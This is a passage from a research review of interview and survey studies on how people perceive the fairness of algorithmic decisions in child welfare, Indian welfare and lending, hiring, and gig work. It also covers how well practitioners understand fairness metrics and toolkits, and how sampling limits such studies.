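Child welfare agencies investigate suspected abuse and neglect, and can remove children from their parents. Some use predictive software to help decide which families need attention. For *Toward Algorithmic Accountability in Public Services* (2019), Brown, Chouldechova and colleagues held workshops with 83 people, including families involved with these agencies, agency staff and people from organisations that provide services. They found that general distrust of the existing system contributed significantly to participants' discomfort with algorithms. According to *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020), which summarises the workshops, participants also worried that the software would perpetuate bias, miss the context of a family's life and distort caseworkers' decisions.

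More accurate software will not do much to reassure people who distrust the agency using it. Brown and colleagues recommend more transparency and better communication, which should help where the distrust comes from misunderstanding. These measures may help less with parents who distrust an agency because of how it has treated them, since they may already understand it well.

Participants' reactions to one workshop scenario depended heavily on its wording. Chouldechova's (2020) slides on the study, *Affected Community Perspectives on Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Services*, report that participants approved of offering young mothers support such as home visits. But they heard a threat when the offer also told a mother that mothers like her had a 1 in 5 chance of having their child removed. They wholly opposed any mention of a statistical tool.

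This complicates a point from the COMPAS debate, that being flagged may benefit people if it brings them help. The participants wanted the help but objected to the prediction. It isn't clear whether they would have accepted the tool if the agency hadn't told them about it. An agency could treat their objection as a reason to keep such a tool quiet, contrary to the transparency that Brown and colleagues recommend.

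Some people oppose the use of predictive tools altogether. *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022) describes how parents and teachers in St. Paul, Minnesota, organised to block software that would have assessed which children were at risk of entering the juvenile justice system.

For *Calculated Risks*, Washington (2026) interviewed 12 Black parents affected by a model that New York City uses to predict future maltreatment. Each parent took part in three interviews, which would make 36, though the abstract counts 39. Parents could not see the model's decisions but described feeling their effects in the services they had to accept and in how caseworkers treated them. Some who had suffered domestic violence said that the agency's involvement had put them in more danger. Several reported that being flagged had moved them up the queue for public housing.

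Washington concludes, largely from more than 1,200 pages of documents, that inputs such as postcode and case history build racism into the model. The interviews are good evidence of what it was like to be under the agency's scrutiny. They are weaker evidence about the model, because parents who never saw a score could not know which decisions it had changed.

### Categories that do not travel to India

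Most research on how people see algorithmic fairness comes from the West. Starke, Baleis and colleagues (2021) reviewed 39 studies in *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, and 23 of them took place in the United States. For *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021) held hour-long interviews about India with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers who had spent at least ten years working with marginalised communities or on social justice. These people could compare many cases, but they mostly described what had happened to others.

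They questioned the categories that American audits use. Those audits focus mostly on race and gender, but in India religion and caste, an inherited social rank, matter at least as much. The usual clues to group membership also work differently there. A surname can reveal caste or religion, but a postcode may be a poor clue where slums stand next to expensive houses. One computer scientist said that owning a motorbike is a nuisance in Mumbai but a sign of wealth in a village.

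Interviewees also challenged auditors' rarely stated assumption that each record in a dataset describes one person. Indian women often borrow phones, and male heads of households may answer surveys on their behalf. One researcher had found women who expected credit scoring to be biased against them, so they took out loans in male relatives' names and then repaid them. An auditor comparing men's and women's repayment records would have attributed these women's repayments to the men, and might have concluded that scoring men higher was justified.

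Nearly all of the interviewees discussed "reservations" as a way to make algorithms fair. These are quotas set out in the Indian constitution to repair centuries of oppression, originally meant for Dalits (the people the caste system treats worst) and indigenous groups. They can conflict sharply with the four-fifths rule, an American metric. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 places, and 100 of the applicants belong to a group with a 30% quota. The system admits 30% of that group and about 8% of everyone else, so the impact ratio for everyone else is 0.26. An auditor who applied the four-fifths rule would report severe bias, but a supporter of reservations would say the system was working as intended.

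Several interviewees thought biased outputs were only part of the problem, because people also had no way to complain. The automated systems no longer included the officials and front-line workers who used to sort out problems with welfare payments. One researcher said that when a central server stops someone's welfare, communities "don't know who to go to to fix the problem".

Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that making a model's outputs fair can be superficial when the people it affects are far removed from the people who build it. Their interviews support this as a warning about what an audit can miss, but don't show how often each failure happens. Measuring that would require records that, according to the interviewees, Indian authorities often do not publish.

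### Whose fairness a hiring system serves

The people involved in a hiring system want different things from it. For *Mapping Stakeholder Needs to Multi-Sided Fairness in Candidate Recommendation for Algorithmic Hiring*, Kaya and Bogers (2025) studied the system at Jobindex, a recruitment agency that owns Denmark's largest job portal and employs Kaya. The agency has a database of more than 160,000 CVs. When a company wants to fill a job, software suggests a ranked list of candidates, and a recruiter decides whom to contact. Kaya and Bogers interviewed nine job seekers, ten recruiters, 16 other employees of the agency and representatives of five companies, for 30 to 45 minutes each.

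The researchers first asked what fairness in hiring meant. People in every group largely agreed that employers should look at qualifications and ignore age, gender and origin. They agreed less about what counted as a qualification. One employee in sales included personality, and another included cultural fit. A company manager thought fairness included doing what was best for the team. Some job seekers wanted employers to ignore personality altogether.

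Recruiters' limited time caused another conflict. If fairness means that every qualified person has the same chance, someone must look at all of them. An HR manager described starting at the top of the list and stopping at 30 good candidates, although the second page might have just as many. A recruiter admitted to getting distracted at around the twentieth CV. One job seeker sympathised, saying a company can't spend a month screening 100 people for the sake of fairness.

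One recruiter said that fairness included not sending people jobs for which they would never get an interview, and some job seekers likewise did not want to waste their time. Others wanted as many people as possible to see each job. Withholding jobs to save candidates' time can mean carrying out a client's discrimination. The agency's staff said that some clients asked for nobody close to retirement, or for no women with small children. A recruiter trying to save a 62-year-old's time would not send them a job from a client who refused people close to retirement.

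The companies had their own complaint. Two sales managers thought a small firm should be able to reach the same candidates as a large one, and one suspected recruiters worked harder for big brands that would buy again. Shifting recruiters' time to a small firm may help it, but leaves less time for other clients.

Later in the interview, Kaya and Bogers asked people how they would judge a list of 20 suggested candidates. Many compared groups, whereas earlier they had talked about individuals. The interviewers had already given them a definition of fairness that compared groups, which may have encouraged the change. A common answer was that the list should match the pool of qualified people. Only one person fully supported equal quotas, though four of the nine job seekers wanted a diverse list.

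These wishes cannot all be met. Suppose 100 people are qualified for a job and 20 are women. A list of 20 that matches the pool has four women and 16 men, and everyone has a 1 in 5 chance of appearing on it. If the list has ten women and ten men, each woman's chance rises to 1 in 2 and each man's falls to 1 in 8. The second list is more diverse, but it breaks the rule most people started with.

Kaya and Bogers suggest conditional demographic parity, a metric that fits the first list. It requires a system to select the same share of qualified people from each group. This sensibly summarizes what most of their interviewees said, but it depends heavily on how "qualified" is defined. Kaya and Bogers point out that past discrimination can affect who has the right experience, and the interviewees disagreed about whether the definition should include personality and cultural fit.

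### What recurs and what depends on the setting

Chouldechova's slides divide fairness into four kinds, taken from research on organisations. Distributive justice concerns outcomes, procedural justice the process that produces them, informational justice the explanations people get, and interpersonal justice whether people are treated with dignity. The metrics in the COMPAS dispute are all distributive, but affected people in very different places often complain about the other three kinds.

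Affected people want reasons and someone to argue with. Several Danish job seekers said that a fair process would tell them why they had failed, and one asked for "a decent reject". The Indian experts described welfare claimants who could not find out why their payments had stopped. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (2026) covers Indian gig workers, who get jobs one at a time through an app. It reports that workers believed unseen humans were behind decisions about pay and orders, even when the decisions were automated. Workers who believe this can blame someone, but they still have nobody to appeal to.

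Several complaints are about dignity. The Californian participants objected to demeaning search results, and Indian gig workers to the selfies an app required to verify their identity. Sambasivan and colleagues describe trackers with cameras and microphones that some Indian cities gave to sanitation workers, many of them Dalits. Some women avoided the toilet for fear that the camera would film them. *Skin-Deep Bias* (2026) cites earlier research on hiring, in which candidates felt that using software to read their emotions in video interviews was unjust both as a procedure and in how it treated them.

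People also want to be judged as individuals. One of the Californians complained that companies were "just basing it on what they think I am". This is hard to fix because any system that learns from examples judges people partly by how others have behaved. Giving it more information about each person helps only up to a point, and can be intrusive. Some Indian lending apps judged applicants by whether they called their parents every day and had more than 58 contacts in their phones, which few people would call fair even though these details are individual.

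Other views vary with the setting. People worry about different groups, such as Black Americans, Dalits or, among the Danish job seekers, older workers. Quotas were central to the Indian interviews but had almost no support in the Danish ones. This difference may reflect the two countries' histories, or it may reflect who was interviewed, since the Indian interviewees were mostly experts and activists and the Danish ones were mostly recruitment staff.

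Trust in software also varies. Most of the Californians preferred a human decision-maker, while several of the Indian experts described an excessive faith in automation in their country. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025), a study of Uber's pay, cites research in which workers saw algorithmic management as less fair than human managers. Gig workers' views also differ by employer. In another study the paper cites, workers for Wolt, a food delivery app, found its methods less harsh than Uber's.

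Some disputes are about a single rule. An Indian platform may consider it fair to assign drivers any job within five kilometres, or to record a late start after a five-minute delay, but drivers may disagree. An auditor could confirm that the platform applied the five-minute rule equally to everyone and still miss the drivers' complaint, which is about the rule itself.

### Do people call unfair whatever goes against them?

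Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), in *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested how much losing out from an algorithm's decision affects whether people think it is fair. Their study addresses the possible objection that all of these complaints come from people who lost out. They recruited workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and analysed 579 responses. They told the workers that a new algorithm would decide who earned a "Masters" qualification, which gives access to better-paid work.

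Some workers saw a table in which the algorithm made mistakes about every group at nearly the same rate, around 6%. Others saw large differences, such as errors for 2.6% of men and 10.7% of women. Each worker then received a random pass or fail, presented as the algorithm's decision, and rated the process on a seven-point scale. Receiving a fail lowered the average rating by about 1.0 point, while seeing the table with large differences lowered it by about 0.4.

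This is a serious problem for anyone who treats complaints as a measure of bias. Neither the workers who failed nor those who passed had done anything to deserve their result, so the difference between their ratings must come from the result itself. The comparison with bias is less certain because Wang and colleagues used only one biased table, and a more extreme one might have affected ratings more. The table also did not show whether the errors helped or hurt the groups that had more of them.

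A lower rating after a fail doesn't have to be selfish either. About three quarters of the workers had expected to pass, and if they knew that their work was good, a fail was evidence that the algorithm made mistakes. Two of the six statements they rated were about mistakes and the quality of the decisions, so a lower rating was reasonable. Workers who had expected to fail also gave lower ratings when they did, which looks more selfish, but they may not have thought that they deserved to fail. One woman over 54 had expected to fail because the biased table suggested that the system would put her at a disadvantage.

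Self-interest also doesn't explain some of the other results. The biased table showed four times as many errors for women as for men, yet women did not react to it noticeably more strongly than men. Among workers with more than a bachelor's degree, ratings barely depended on their own result, although this group had only 70 people.

Interview studies are prone to this problem because they often seek out people who have had a bad result. Washington chose parents affected by a risk model. *AI Trust Reshaping Administrative Burdens* (2025), a study of American food benefits, draws on interviews with ten people who had each been rejected at least once. This is a sensible way to learn about rejection, but it leaves no one to compare these people with.

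Unlike a rating scale, an interviewer can ask people why they find something unfair, and some of the reasons they give do not depend on having lost out themselves. Participants in the child welfare workshops liked the home visits but still opposed the tool. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* describes a strike observed in Delhi, where delivery workers protested because the company had cut their pay while new hires earned more for the same work. Some workers whose pay had not changed joined them. Kaya and Bogers surveyed 246 job seekers to find people to interview, and half said they had never experienced discrimination or unfair treatment while looking for work. Most of them had presumably been rejected at some point, so people evidently do not call every rejection unfair.

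Other people can sometimes confirm why someone was treated unfairly. In the same survey, 74 job seekers said they had been treated unfairly, and they most often suspected age as the cause. The agency's staff said separately that clients asked them to leave out candidates near retirement. The staff had little to gain by inventing this, since it reflected badly on their clients. Their account makes the job seekers' suspicion more credible, but it supports a complaint about employers, not about the software that ranked the CVs.

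The reply therefore works for particular complaints that someone can check, but less well as a general defence of interviews, because people can give sincere and detailed reasons for a judgement that came from their result. If Wang and colleagues had interviewed the workers who failed, many could probably have explained at length why the process was unfair, and an interviewer could not have known that they would have said something milder if they had passed. To find that out, researchers would also have to interview people who passed, and preferably ask both groups about the process before they learned their results.

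## What people make of fairness metrics when shown them

In most of the studies so far, interviewers asked people to talk about fairness in their own words. Because the answers are hard to turn into a rule that software could follow or an auditor could test, some researchers show people a metric and ask them to explain, judge or use it.

Researchers often use think-aloud sessions to study how people understand fairness metrics. They give participants a task, such as comparing two cases on a screen, and ask them to keep saying what they are thinking as they work. Recording both what people do and what they say makes it easier to notice when the two don't match, or when someone stumbles over a word the researchers thought was clear.

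### Five rules for choosing job candidates

Sarkar and Liem (2024), in *It's the most fair thing to do*, asked 17 professionals in the Netherlands, including HR managers, diversity officers and a chief executive, to judge five fairness metrics. The interviewer explained each metric in plain language and asked participants to think aloud about it, then showed them a picture of the metric applied to a set of applicants and asked for more comments. After each metric, they rated from 1 to 5 how well they understood it, how fair it was and how much it would help gender balance. They rated the metrics again after seeing all five. The interviews averaged about 75 minutes.

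The interviewer presented the metrics as rules for deciding which applicants go through to the next stage. Sarkar and Liem left out any mention of algorithms because people may judge the same decision differently depending on whether they think a person or a machine made it.

| Rule | What it requires | Final ratings of its fairness | Common objection to using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | The same share of men and of women goes through | Divided | If few women apply, few go through |
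| Equal opportunity | Of the people an earlier committee picked, the same share of men and of women goes through | Mostly unfair | It copies the committee's bias |
| Calibration | Men and women with the same score were equally likely to be picked by the earlier committee | Mostly unfair | Nobody knows what the scores are based on |
| Similar treatment | Two similar candidates get the same decision | Mostly fair | No two candidates are really alike |
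| Counterfactual fairness | Changing only a candidate's gender would not change the decision | Mostly fair | It would improve gender balance very slowly |

Participants generally said they understood the rules, except for calibration, which most found confusing or illogical. They would not readily use any of the five. A recruiter called similar treatment "the most fair thing to do, but it doesn't make any sense". An assistant professor who hired staff explained one difficulty with the example of a man and a woman who finished their doctorates in the same year and published 16 papers each, but the woman had less working time because she took maternity leave twice. Someone has to decide whether these two candidates are similar before applying the rule.

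Some of these objections apply to the rules only as Sarkar and Liem presented them. An executive asked what equal selection rates would mean with three applicants. That problem is a good reason not to impose the rule on a small hiring committee, but a weak reason not to use the same metric to audit software that has handled thousands of applications. Equal opportunity normally compares people who are truly qualified. Employers told Sarkar and Liem that they couldn't follow what became of the people they rejected, so the interviewer used an earlier committee's choices as the measure of who was qualified. Many participants then disliked the rule because they didn't trust the committee. They might have liked it better with a measure they trusted, though their objection also applies to any software that learns from past hiring decisions.

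Some people also seem to have understood less than they said. In one example, 70 men and 30 women apply, and 30% of each group goes through, or 21 men and nine women. A diversity adviser said of this rule that the men had more chance of being hired than the women. This is true if it means that the person hired will probably be a man, but not if it means that each man has better odds, since every applicant has the same 30% chance of going through. According to Sarkar and Liem, three people, including this adviser, also suggested making the selection rate proportional to the make-up of the applicant pool, but equal selection rates already keep the share of women at 30%. They may have meant something else, but the ratings can't settle this because people were rating their own understanding.

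### Working out which metric someone wants

In a metric-elicitation interview, the researcher tries to work out which metric best matches a person's idea of fairness, partly by asking about particular cases. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2021) describes video interviews of this kind with 12 people. Eight were social work students, five of whom had experience as social workers, and four were parents who were not under investigation. They looked at made-up reports of child abuse, based on real records, and at software that marked each report as high or low risk. The interviews lasted about 90 minutes and had four stages.

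1. The participant compared pairs of reports without seeing the software's predictions, and said whether the two should get the same prediction or one should take priority. The first pairs differed in only one respect, such as the child's age, and later ones in several. The interviewer also asked whether a fair system had to satisfy each of three group metrics.
2. The participant compared random pairs with the predictions showing, and pointed out any that seemed unfair.
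3. The participant ranked how much each detail should count in deciding whether two reports were similar. The screen then arranged all the reports by their similarity to a chosen one, so that the participant could look for similar families with different predictions.
4. The participant chose groups to compare, and saw a chart of how the software performed for each.

The three group metrics were equal error rates, equal rates of high-risk predictions, and ignoring an attribute. The interviewer asked about each metric for five attributes: the child's age and gender, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the suspected abuser's gender. This gave 60 answers per metric. People supported equal error rates in 40 answers, equal rates of high-risk predictions in 26, and ignoring the attribute in 25.

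The modest lead for equal error rates in these totals is hard to interpret because people with much the same view could give opposite answers. One social work student supported equal error rates but didn't think the software's accuracy should be lowered for any group to achieve them. Another rejected equal error rates because achieving them might mean lowering accuracy for some group.

Cheng and colleagues found that people had understood the questions in at least three ways. Some thought they were being asked whether meeting the metric would be enough to make the software fair, others whether the software had to meet it to be fair, and others whether someone should force the software to meet it. One parent who said no to equal rates of high-risk predictions thought similar rates would be ideal but not essential. Another said no because adjusting the software to balance the rates would be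 "manipulating the situation".

People may also have supported equal error rates because they wanted equal accuracy, which is a different metric. Many said the software should be equally accurate for everyone, and the interviewer had described the metric partly in terms of accuracy. But equal accuracy doesn't guarantee equal error rates. Suppose two groups each have 100 children, 50 of them in danger, and the software is right about 80 children in each group. In the first group, all 20 mistakes are children in danger whom it missed, and in the second, all 20 are safe children it wrongly flagged. The accuracy is the same, but the software misses 40% of the children in danger in the first group and none in the second. The interviewer did show people pictures that separated the two kinds of mistake, so some of them probably understood the difference, but the totals don't show how many.

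Comparing individual reports avoids some of these problems, because people can say which child seems to be in more danger without understanding a metric. But all 12 people agreed on only one of the 14 pairs, in which one allegation was more serious than the other. When two reports differed only in the child's age, six people gave priority to the younger child and five wanted to treat both equally. The comparisons became harder as the reports differed in more ways. Some people invented stories to fill in what the reports left out, and one person counted the points in favour of each child and chose the one ahead by two to one.

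Participants also sometimes called a prediction "unfair" when they thought it was wrong. One objected to a low-risk label for a child whose only parent had been accused of substance abuse. When the interviewer asked, the participant said the objection didn't come from a comparison with a similar case. Cheng and colleagues say this makes the answers harder to interpret, because their method is designed to find unfairness between cases. But it also shows what fairness can mean to people, since this participant considered a system unfair if it failed a child, regardless of how it treated other children.

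### Giving practitioners a toolkit

Developers can get fairness metrics from toolkits, free collections of code for measuring differences between groups and adjusting software to reduce them. AI Fairness 360, made by IBM, had more than 70 metrics in 2022. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) watched 11 practitioners use AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn, a toolkit that Microsoft started. All 11 had run into fairness problems at work, but none had used a fairness toolkit before.

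Before the interview, each person spent 30 to 60 minutes building a model to predict student performance from Portuguese school data, so that teachers could decide who needed extra tutoring. In the hour-long interview, they explained their choices, explored both toolkits while thinking aloud, then picked one and tried to use it on their model.

Nine of the 11 participants assumed that a student's sex was sensitive information, and most of them tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such information. None of those who did considered whether other details in the data might stand in for what they had removed, a routine check at many of the lenders that Black and colleagues studied. The toolkits did not cause this, since people had already made these choices when they built their models.

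The toolkits influenced how people defined the problem. Seven participants started by predicting a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to sorting people into categories when they saw that both toolkits had more support for it. This can change who gets help, because a model that only predicts pass or fail doesn't distinguish a student who is likely to fail by one mark from one who is likely to fail by ten. Only two people in the study objected to changing the problem to suit the tool.

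Several participants said they would want to consult experts on education or the law. But when observed writing code, most copied it from the toolkits' examples, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of metric might mean. A conventional interview could easily have missed this. Participants had no expert to ask and little time, so this doesn't prove they would do the same at work. But several said they would also look for a quick solution there, as did 14 of the 24 people who answered a similar question in a separate survey.

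In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) tested more directly whether toolkits change what people look for. They interviewed 30 practitioners, 20 of whom had already used one of the same two toolkits. The other ten did one task without a toolkit, had a tutorial on one of the toolkits, and then did a second task. The first task was to predict which patients would be readmitted to a hospital within 30 days. The second was to predict how much medical care people would use, to help an insurance company set prices.

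These ten participants had a broader view of what counted as a fairness problem after the tutorial on the toolkits. Before it, they didn't naturally think about whether the model's outputs were fair to different groups. Afterwards, they discussed possible unfairness, compared metrics and considered how much accuracy to give up for fairness. However, the interviewer had also spent about an hour asking them about harm, and one participant said that this discussion had influenced them more than the toolkit. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed another group to do both tasks and answer the same questions without a tutorial.

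The toolkits widened people's thinking only about the model's outputs. Balayn and colleagues saw no sign that the toolkits made people think more or less about other harms, such as invading privacy or building a system that should not exist. The insurance task gave participants an obvious opportunity to raise such harms, since someone might object to an insurer charging sick people more even if the model's error rates were equal.

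Toolkits may also have encouraged some people to stop examining fairness too soon. Twelve of the 30 participants used them uncritically, for instance by running every metric without asking what it meant, or by declaring a model satisfactory once certain numbers looked good. Six of the ten newcomers did this, compared with two of the 11 most experienced people. Experience may make people more critical, or people who don't think critically about fairness may be less likely to keep working on it. One experienced participant thought the toolkits' greatest benefit was showing practitioners how difficult fairness is.

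### How much people understand

Unlike these studies, *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias* (Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) systematically tested whether people understood the metrics. The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers online and gave them a dashboard showing how fairly software recommended vacancies to 10,000 invented job seekers. The researchers had deliberately designed the data to disadvantage women, people aged 54 and over, and people who did not speak the local language.

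The dashboard displayed four metrics for each group. One compared the group's rate of recommendations with the average rate, and another was the impact ratio. The third measured how often similar people got the same recommendation, and the fourth measured how often a person's recommendation would change if something like their gender were different. The dashboard combined the four into an overall score, and users could set the weight of each metric.

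The session took about 70 minutes. After a tutorial, participants answered nine questions that tested their understanding. They then used the dashboard to find the worst-off group on an attribute of their choice, set the weights of the four metrics, and look for the cause of a bias. Finally, they retook the test and rated their own understanding of the tool.

The median test score was 40% before the tasks and 43% after. How well people felt they understood was only weakly correlated with how well they did (0.26). Their sense of understanding was more closely correlated with how comfortable they had said they were with fairness metrics beforehand (0.51), although people who were more comfortable scored little better. HR employees and job seekers had similar scores.

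The 43% is an imperfect measure of how well people understood fairness metrics. Only 16% of the marks were for saying what particular metrics meant, while 72% involved the dashboard's overall score, which most people judging a fairness metric wouldn't need to know about. The test also depended partly on memory. People who tried an early version said things were clear while they were using the dashboard but hard to remember afterwards.

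Two questions about the impact ratio measured understanding more directly. The first asked people to choose the correct meaning of a ratio of 0.75 from a list, and 43 of the 70 did so after using the dashboard. The second asked them to explain the impact ratio in their own words. Of the 43 who had chosen correctly, 16 got no marks for their explanation, even though the right answer was still on the screen. Some may have made little effort because they were doing a long online task for a fixed payment. But eight people who had not chosen the right meaning gave explanations that earned full marks, so multiple-choice questions can underestimate people's understanding as well as overestimate it.

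The impact ratio is easy to read backwards. Verheyden and colleagues define it so that a high ratio is good, yet they warn that some people might think a high ratio means that an algorithm is fair "when it actually indicates the opposite". Their dashboard makes such mistakes more likely because the best value differs between kinds of metric. For example, the best difference from the average rate is zero, and it is better if fewer recommendations change with a person's gender.

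Misunderstanding is a serious problem for any study that counts which metrics people prefer, because someone who has a metric backwards may ask for the reverse of what they want. Neither their confidence nor their job will reveal the mistake. The problem also weakens Sarkar and Liem's evidence that hiring professionals understood four of the five rules. The participants had an interviewer to explain things and over an hour to talk, so they probably understood more than people working alone online, but nobody measured how much more.

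### Can people judge a harm without the formula?

One reply is that people don't need to understand a metric to recognise unfair treatment. Verheyden and colleagues found some support for this. Forty-two of the 70 participants correctly named the worst-off group, and their test scores did not predict who would succeed, though those who spent longer on the task did better. Of the other 28, 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" when the answer was women, and only four named the wrong group.

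But this result supports the reply less than it seems to. The dashboard scored each group and marked good and bad values in traffic-light colours, so participants could find the worst-off group by looking for the lowest score, without deciding whether anyone had been harmed. With only 70 participants, the researchers could also have missed a moderate link between understanding and success.

Other interviews give better evidence that people can judge fairness without knowing the formal metrics. Three practitioners in the study by Balayn and colleagues had no experience with fairness but naturally checked how well their model worked for different groups, without knowing that this kind of check had a name. One of the Dutch professionals, an inclusion specialist, thought it felt wrong for only nine women to go through when 30 had applied. The specialist could make that judgement without knowing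 that the result satisfied equal selection rates.

The reply therefore works when people judge a result they can see, such as a shortlist or a decision about a child. It doesn't work when researchers ask people to choose a metric, or to weight four of them, because they are then choosing results they haven't seen. The inclusion specialist's reaction also doesn't settle what to do. The right response might be to select women at a higher rate or to find out why so few applied, and choosing between these does require some understanding of what each option would change.

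### Checks an interviewer can use

An interviewer can find out whether someone understands a metric by asking them to use it. Suppose 70 men and 30 women applied for a job. The interviewer could show two shortlists of 30 people, one with 21 men and nine women and the other with 15 of each, and ask which follows the rule of equal selection rates. The first does, because it takes 30% of each group, while the second takes about 21% of the men and 50% of the women. The interviewer would then ask which list is fairer. Someone who chooses the second may have misunderstood the rule, or may understand it and disagree with it, and the interviewer can tell which from their answer to the first question.

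Explaining a metric in one's own words is a harder test than picking a definition from a list, and an interviewer, unlike an online form, can follow up on a short answer. Verheyden and colleagues suggest quick questions about direction, such as whether the overall score would go up or down if a group's result got worse. To address the confusion that Cheng and colleagues found, the interviewer can ask separately whether meeting the metric is enough to make a system fair, whether a fair system has to meet it, and whether anyone should force a system to meet it.

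It's less clear what to do when someone fails the comprehension check. Verheyden and colleagues recommend giving more weight to the views of people who understand the metrics when combining preferences into a policy. This would reduce the effect of misreadings, but it could also give less say to people with little schooling or poor English, who may be among those the system treats worst. An interviewer can instead explain the metric differently and repeat the question. This risks steering the answer, since developers in the study by Boufaied and colleagues quickly adopted the definition their interviewers gave them. The interviewer should therefore keep both answers and record the person's reasons, which may be sound even when their choice of metric is not.

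Checking whether people understand a metric takes time. Sarkar and Liem needed 75 minutes to cover five metrics without such checks, and 22 of the 70 people who used the dashboard said they felt overwhelmed. An interviewer who wants to know what people think of a metric and whether they understand it can probably show them only one or two.

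## Who is interviewed, and how far the findings reach

Interviewers hear only from people they can find and who agree to talk. They rarely choose participants at random, because that requires a list to draw from, and nobody has a list of everyone who tests lending models or everyone rejected by hiring software. Most use purposive sampling, choosing people with experience relevant to the question. Many combine it with snowball sampling, finding new participants through the contacts of earlier ones.

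### Two recruitments

To recruit for their main round of interviews, Holstein and colleagues searched the news for stories about biased machine learning products and wrote to people on the teams that made those products. They also emailed their own contacts at more than 30 companies. They asked everyone they contacted to pass the invitation on, and at the end of each interview they asked for more names.

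Many people were keen to take part, but contacts often declined. Some feared that the name of their team or company would leak to the press, and others worried about giving away trade secrets. Some distrusted researchers, who they thought had gained by criticising products from outside instead of helping to improve them. The researchers promised not to link findings to any person, team or company, to destroy the recordings after transcribing them, and to let interviewees review quotations before publication.

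Holstein and colleagues concede that their interviewees may have been "unusually motivated" to deal with unfairness. This strengthens the finding that teams lacked support, since less motivated teams would probably have had even less. But it also means that we can't infer from these interviews that product teams generally care about fairness. Interviewees said that their teams often learned of serious problems from complaints or the press. This may be less common than it appears, since the interviewees were recruited because the press had criticised their products.

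Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people through their professional networks and referrals, and 35 took part: 11 engineers, ten vendors and other outsiders, seven lawyers and seven regulators. They concede that this group doesn't represent everyone who works on fair lending. It included nobody from a small lender or a state regulator, and participants may have left things out because of legal worries or a wish to look good.

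Their recruitment also partly guaranteed one of their findings, a problem they don't discuss. They looked for people with experience of testing for discrimination and reducing it, and then found that every covered lender in the study had a unit for this work. A lender that did no testing would have had nobody for them to interview. Their finding that lenders' methods varied widely is more reliable, because nothing in the recruitment would have produced it.

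Refusals can matter more than the number of interviews. Suppose researchers approach 100 people, each from a different firm, and 35 agree to talk. Of these, 28 (80%) say their firm searches for fairer models. Among all 100 firms, the share could be as low as 28%, if none of the other 65 firms search, or as high as 93%, if they all do. The true share is probably between these extremes, but researchers can't tell where from the interviews alone. If firms that don't search refuse more often, the share will be below 80%.

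### Who is missing

Firms that do no fairness work mostly appear in these studies through other people's descriptions. One of the vendors whom Black and colleagues interviewed described insurers that did not regularly test for bias, but no insurers were interviewed to explain why. In the survey by Holstein and colleagues, however, 36% of respondents said that their own team gave fairness no priority at all. The survey was anonymous and short, which probably made it easier for these people to take part.

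Affected people are harder to find if they don't know that software was used to judge them. Grgić-Hlača, Weller and colleagues (2022), in *Dimensions of Diversity in Human Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness*, surveyed 329 Americans about software used in bail decisions. Only 6.7% had heard of COMPAS, more than five years after ProPublica investigated it. Fewer than 15% had ever attended a bail hearing, even though the researchers made a special effort to recruit people who had been to prison, served on a jury or been the victim of a crime. These figures suggest that a researcher who advertises for people with views on risk scores will miss most of the public, though they don't measure how many defendants are unaware of their own scores.

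First-hand experience was also associated with different opinions. People who had attended a bail hearing rated the use of a defendant's juvenile record 0.7 to 0.8 points less fair on a seven-point scale than other people did. Woodruff and colleagues recruited members of the public and taught them about algorithms, so participants did not need to know about them beforehand, but many then had to imagine being affected. To reach people who have been scored without knowing it, researchers would usually need the agency or company responsible to contact them, and an organisation that expects criticism may refuse.

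This research also includes few people from outside rich Western countries. Like Starke and colleagues, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that most research on perceptions of algorithmic fairness had used American participants, with a few studies from countries such as Germany and the Netherlands. The Indian interviews covered caste and shared phones, subjects that American participants would probably never have raised, however many were interviewed.

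Views of fairness also differ within a country. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked participants how fair it was to use each of eight facts about a defendant, such as previous offences, age and race, when deciding on bail. Average ratings rose by 0.24 points for each of the four steps from "very liberal" to "very conservative", or about one point in total. Participants' age, education, gender and race were not significantly related to their average ratings.

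Researchers who want a range of opinions on fairness often choose people of different races, genders and incomes. These results suggest that this may not be enough, at least for bail in the United States. Woodruff and colleagues built their workshops around race, gender and income, but everyone lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, which is much more liberal than the country as a whole. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues recruited extra right-leaning people, but their sample was still 51% liberal, compared with about 33% of Americans.

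A politically lopsided sample distorts some findings more than others. People across the political spectrum ranked the eight facts in nearly the same order, with the current charge and adult criminal record among the fairest to use and age, gender and race among the least fair. Twelve left-leaning interviewees might therefore give a good idea of which facts people object to most, but they would be a poor guide to how strongly people object, particularly to the use of juvenile misdemeanours, where the gap between the political extremes was about 1.6 points.

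### How many interviews are enough?

The usual advice is to keep interviewing until saturation, the point at which further interviews stop producing new themes. In *How Many Interviews Are Enough?*, Guest, Bunce and Johnson (2006) tested when this happens, using 60 interviews with sex workers in Ghana and Nigeria. The interviews covered how women discuss sex and how honestly they answer researchers' questions about it. Two analysts gave each passage one or more codes, which are short labels for its topic, and counted the new codes after every six interviews.

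The 30 Ghanaian interviews produced 109 codes. The first six interviews supplied 80 of them and the next six another 20, so 92% had appeared by the twelfth interview. The 30 Nigerian interviews added five more, only one of which was new in substance. The researchers concluded that 12 interviews should be enough to understand the common experiences of a fairly uniform group.

Guest and colleagues attached conditions to this finding, though other researchers often cite it as a general rule. The interviewers asked everyone the same questions in the same order, the subject was narrow, and the women had much in common. Guest and colleagues warned that 12 interviews would probably be too few for a varied group or a vague subject, and that researchers comparing groups might want 12 people from each. Interviews about fairness often don't meet these conditions. Black and colleagues interviewed seven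 lawyers and seven regulators, and asked them different questions. Kaya and Bogers interviewed nine job seekers.

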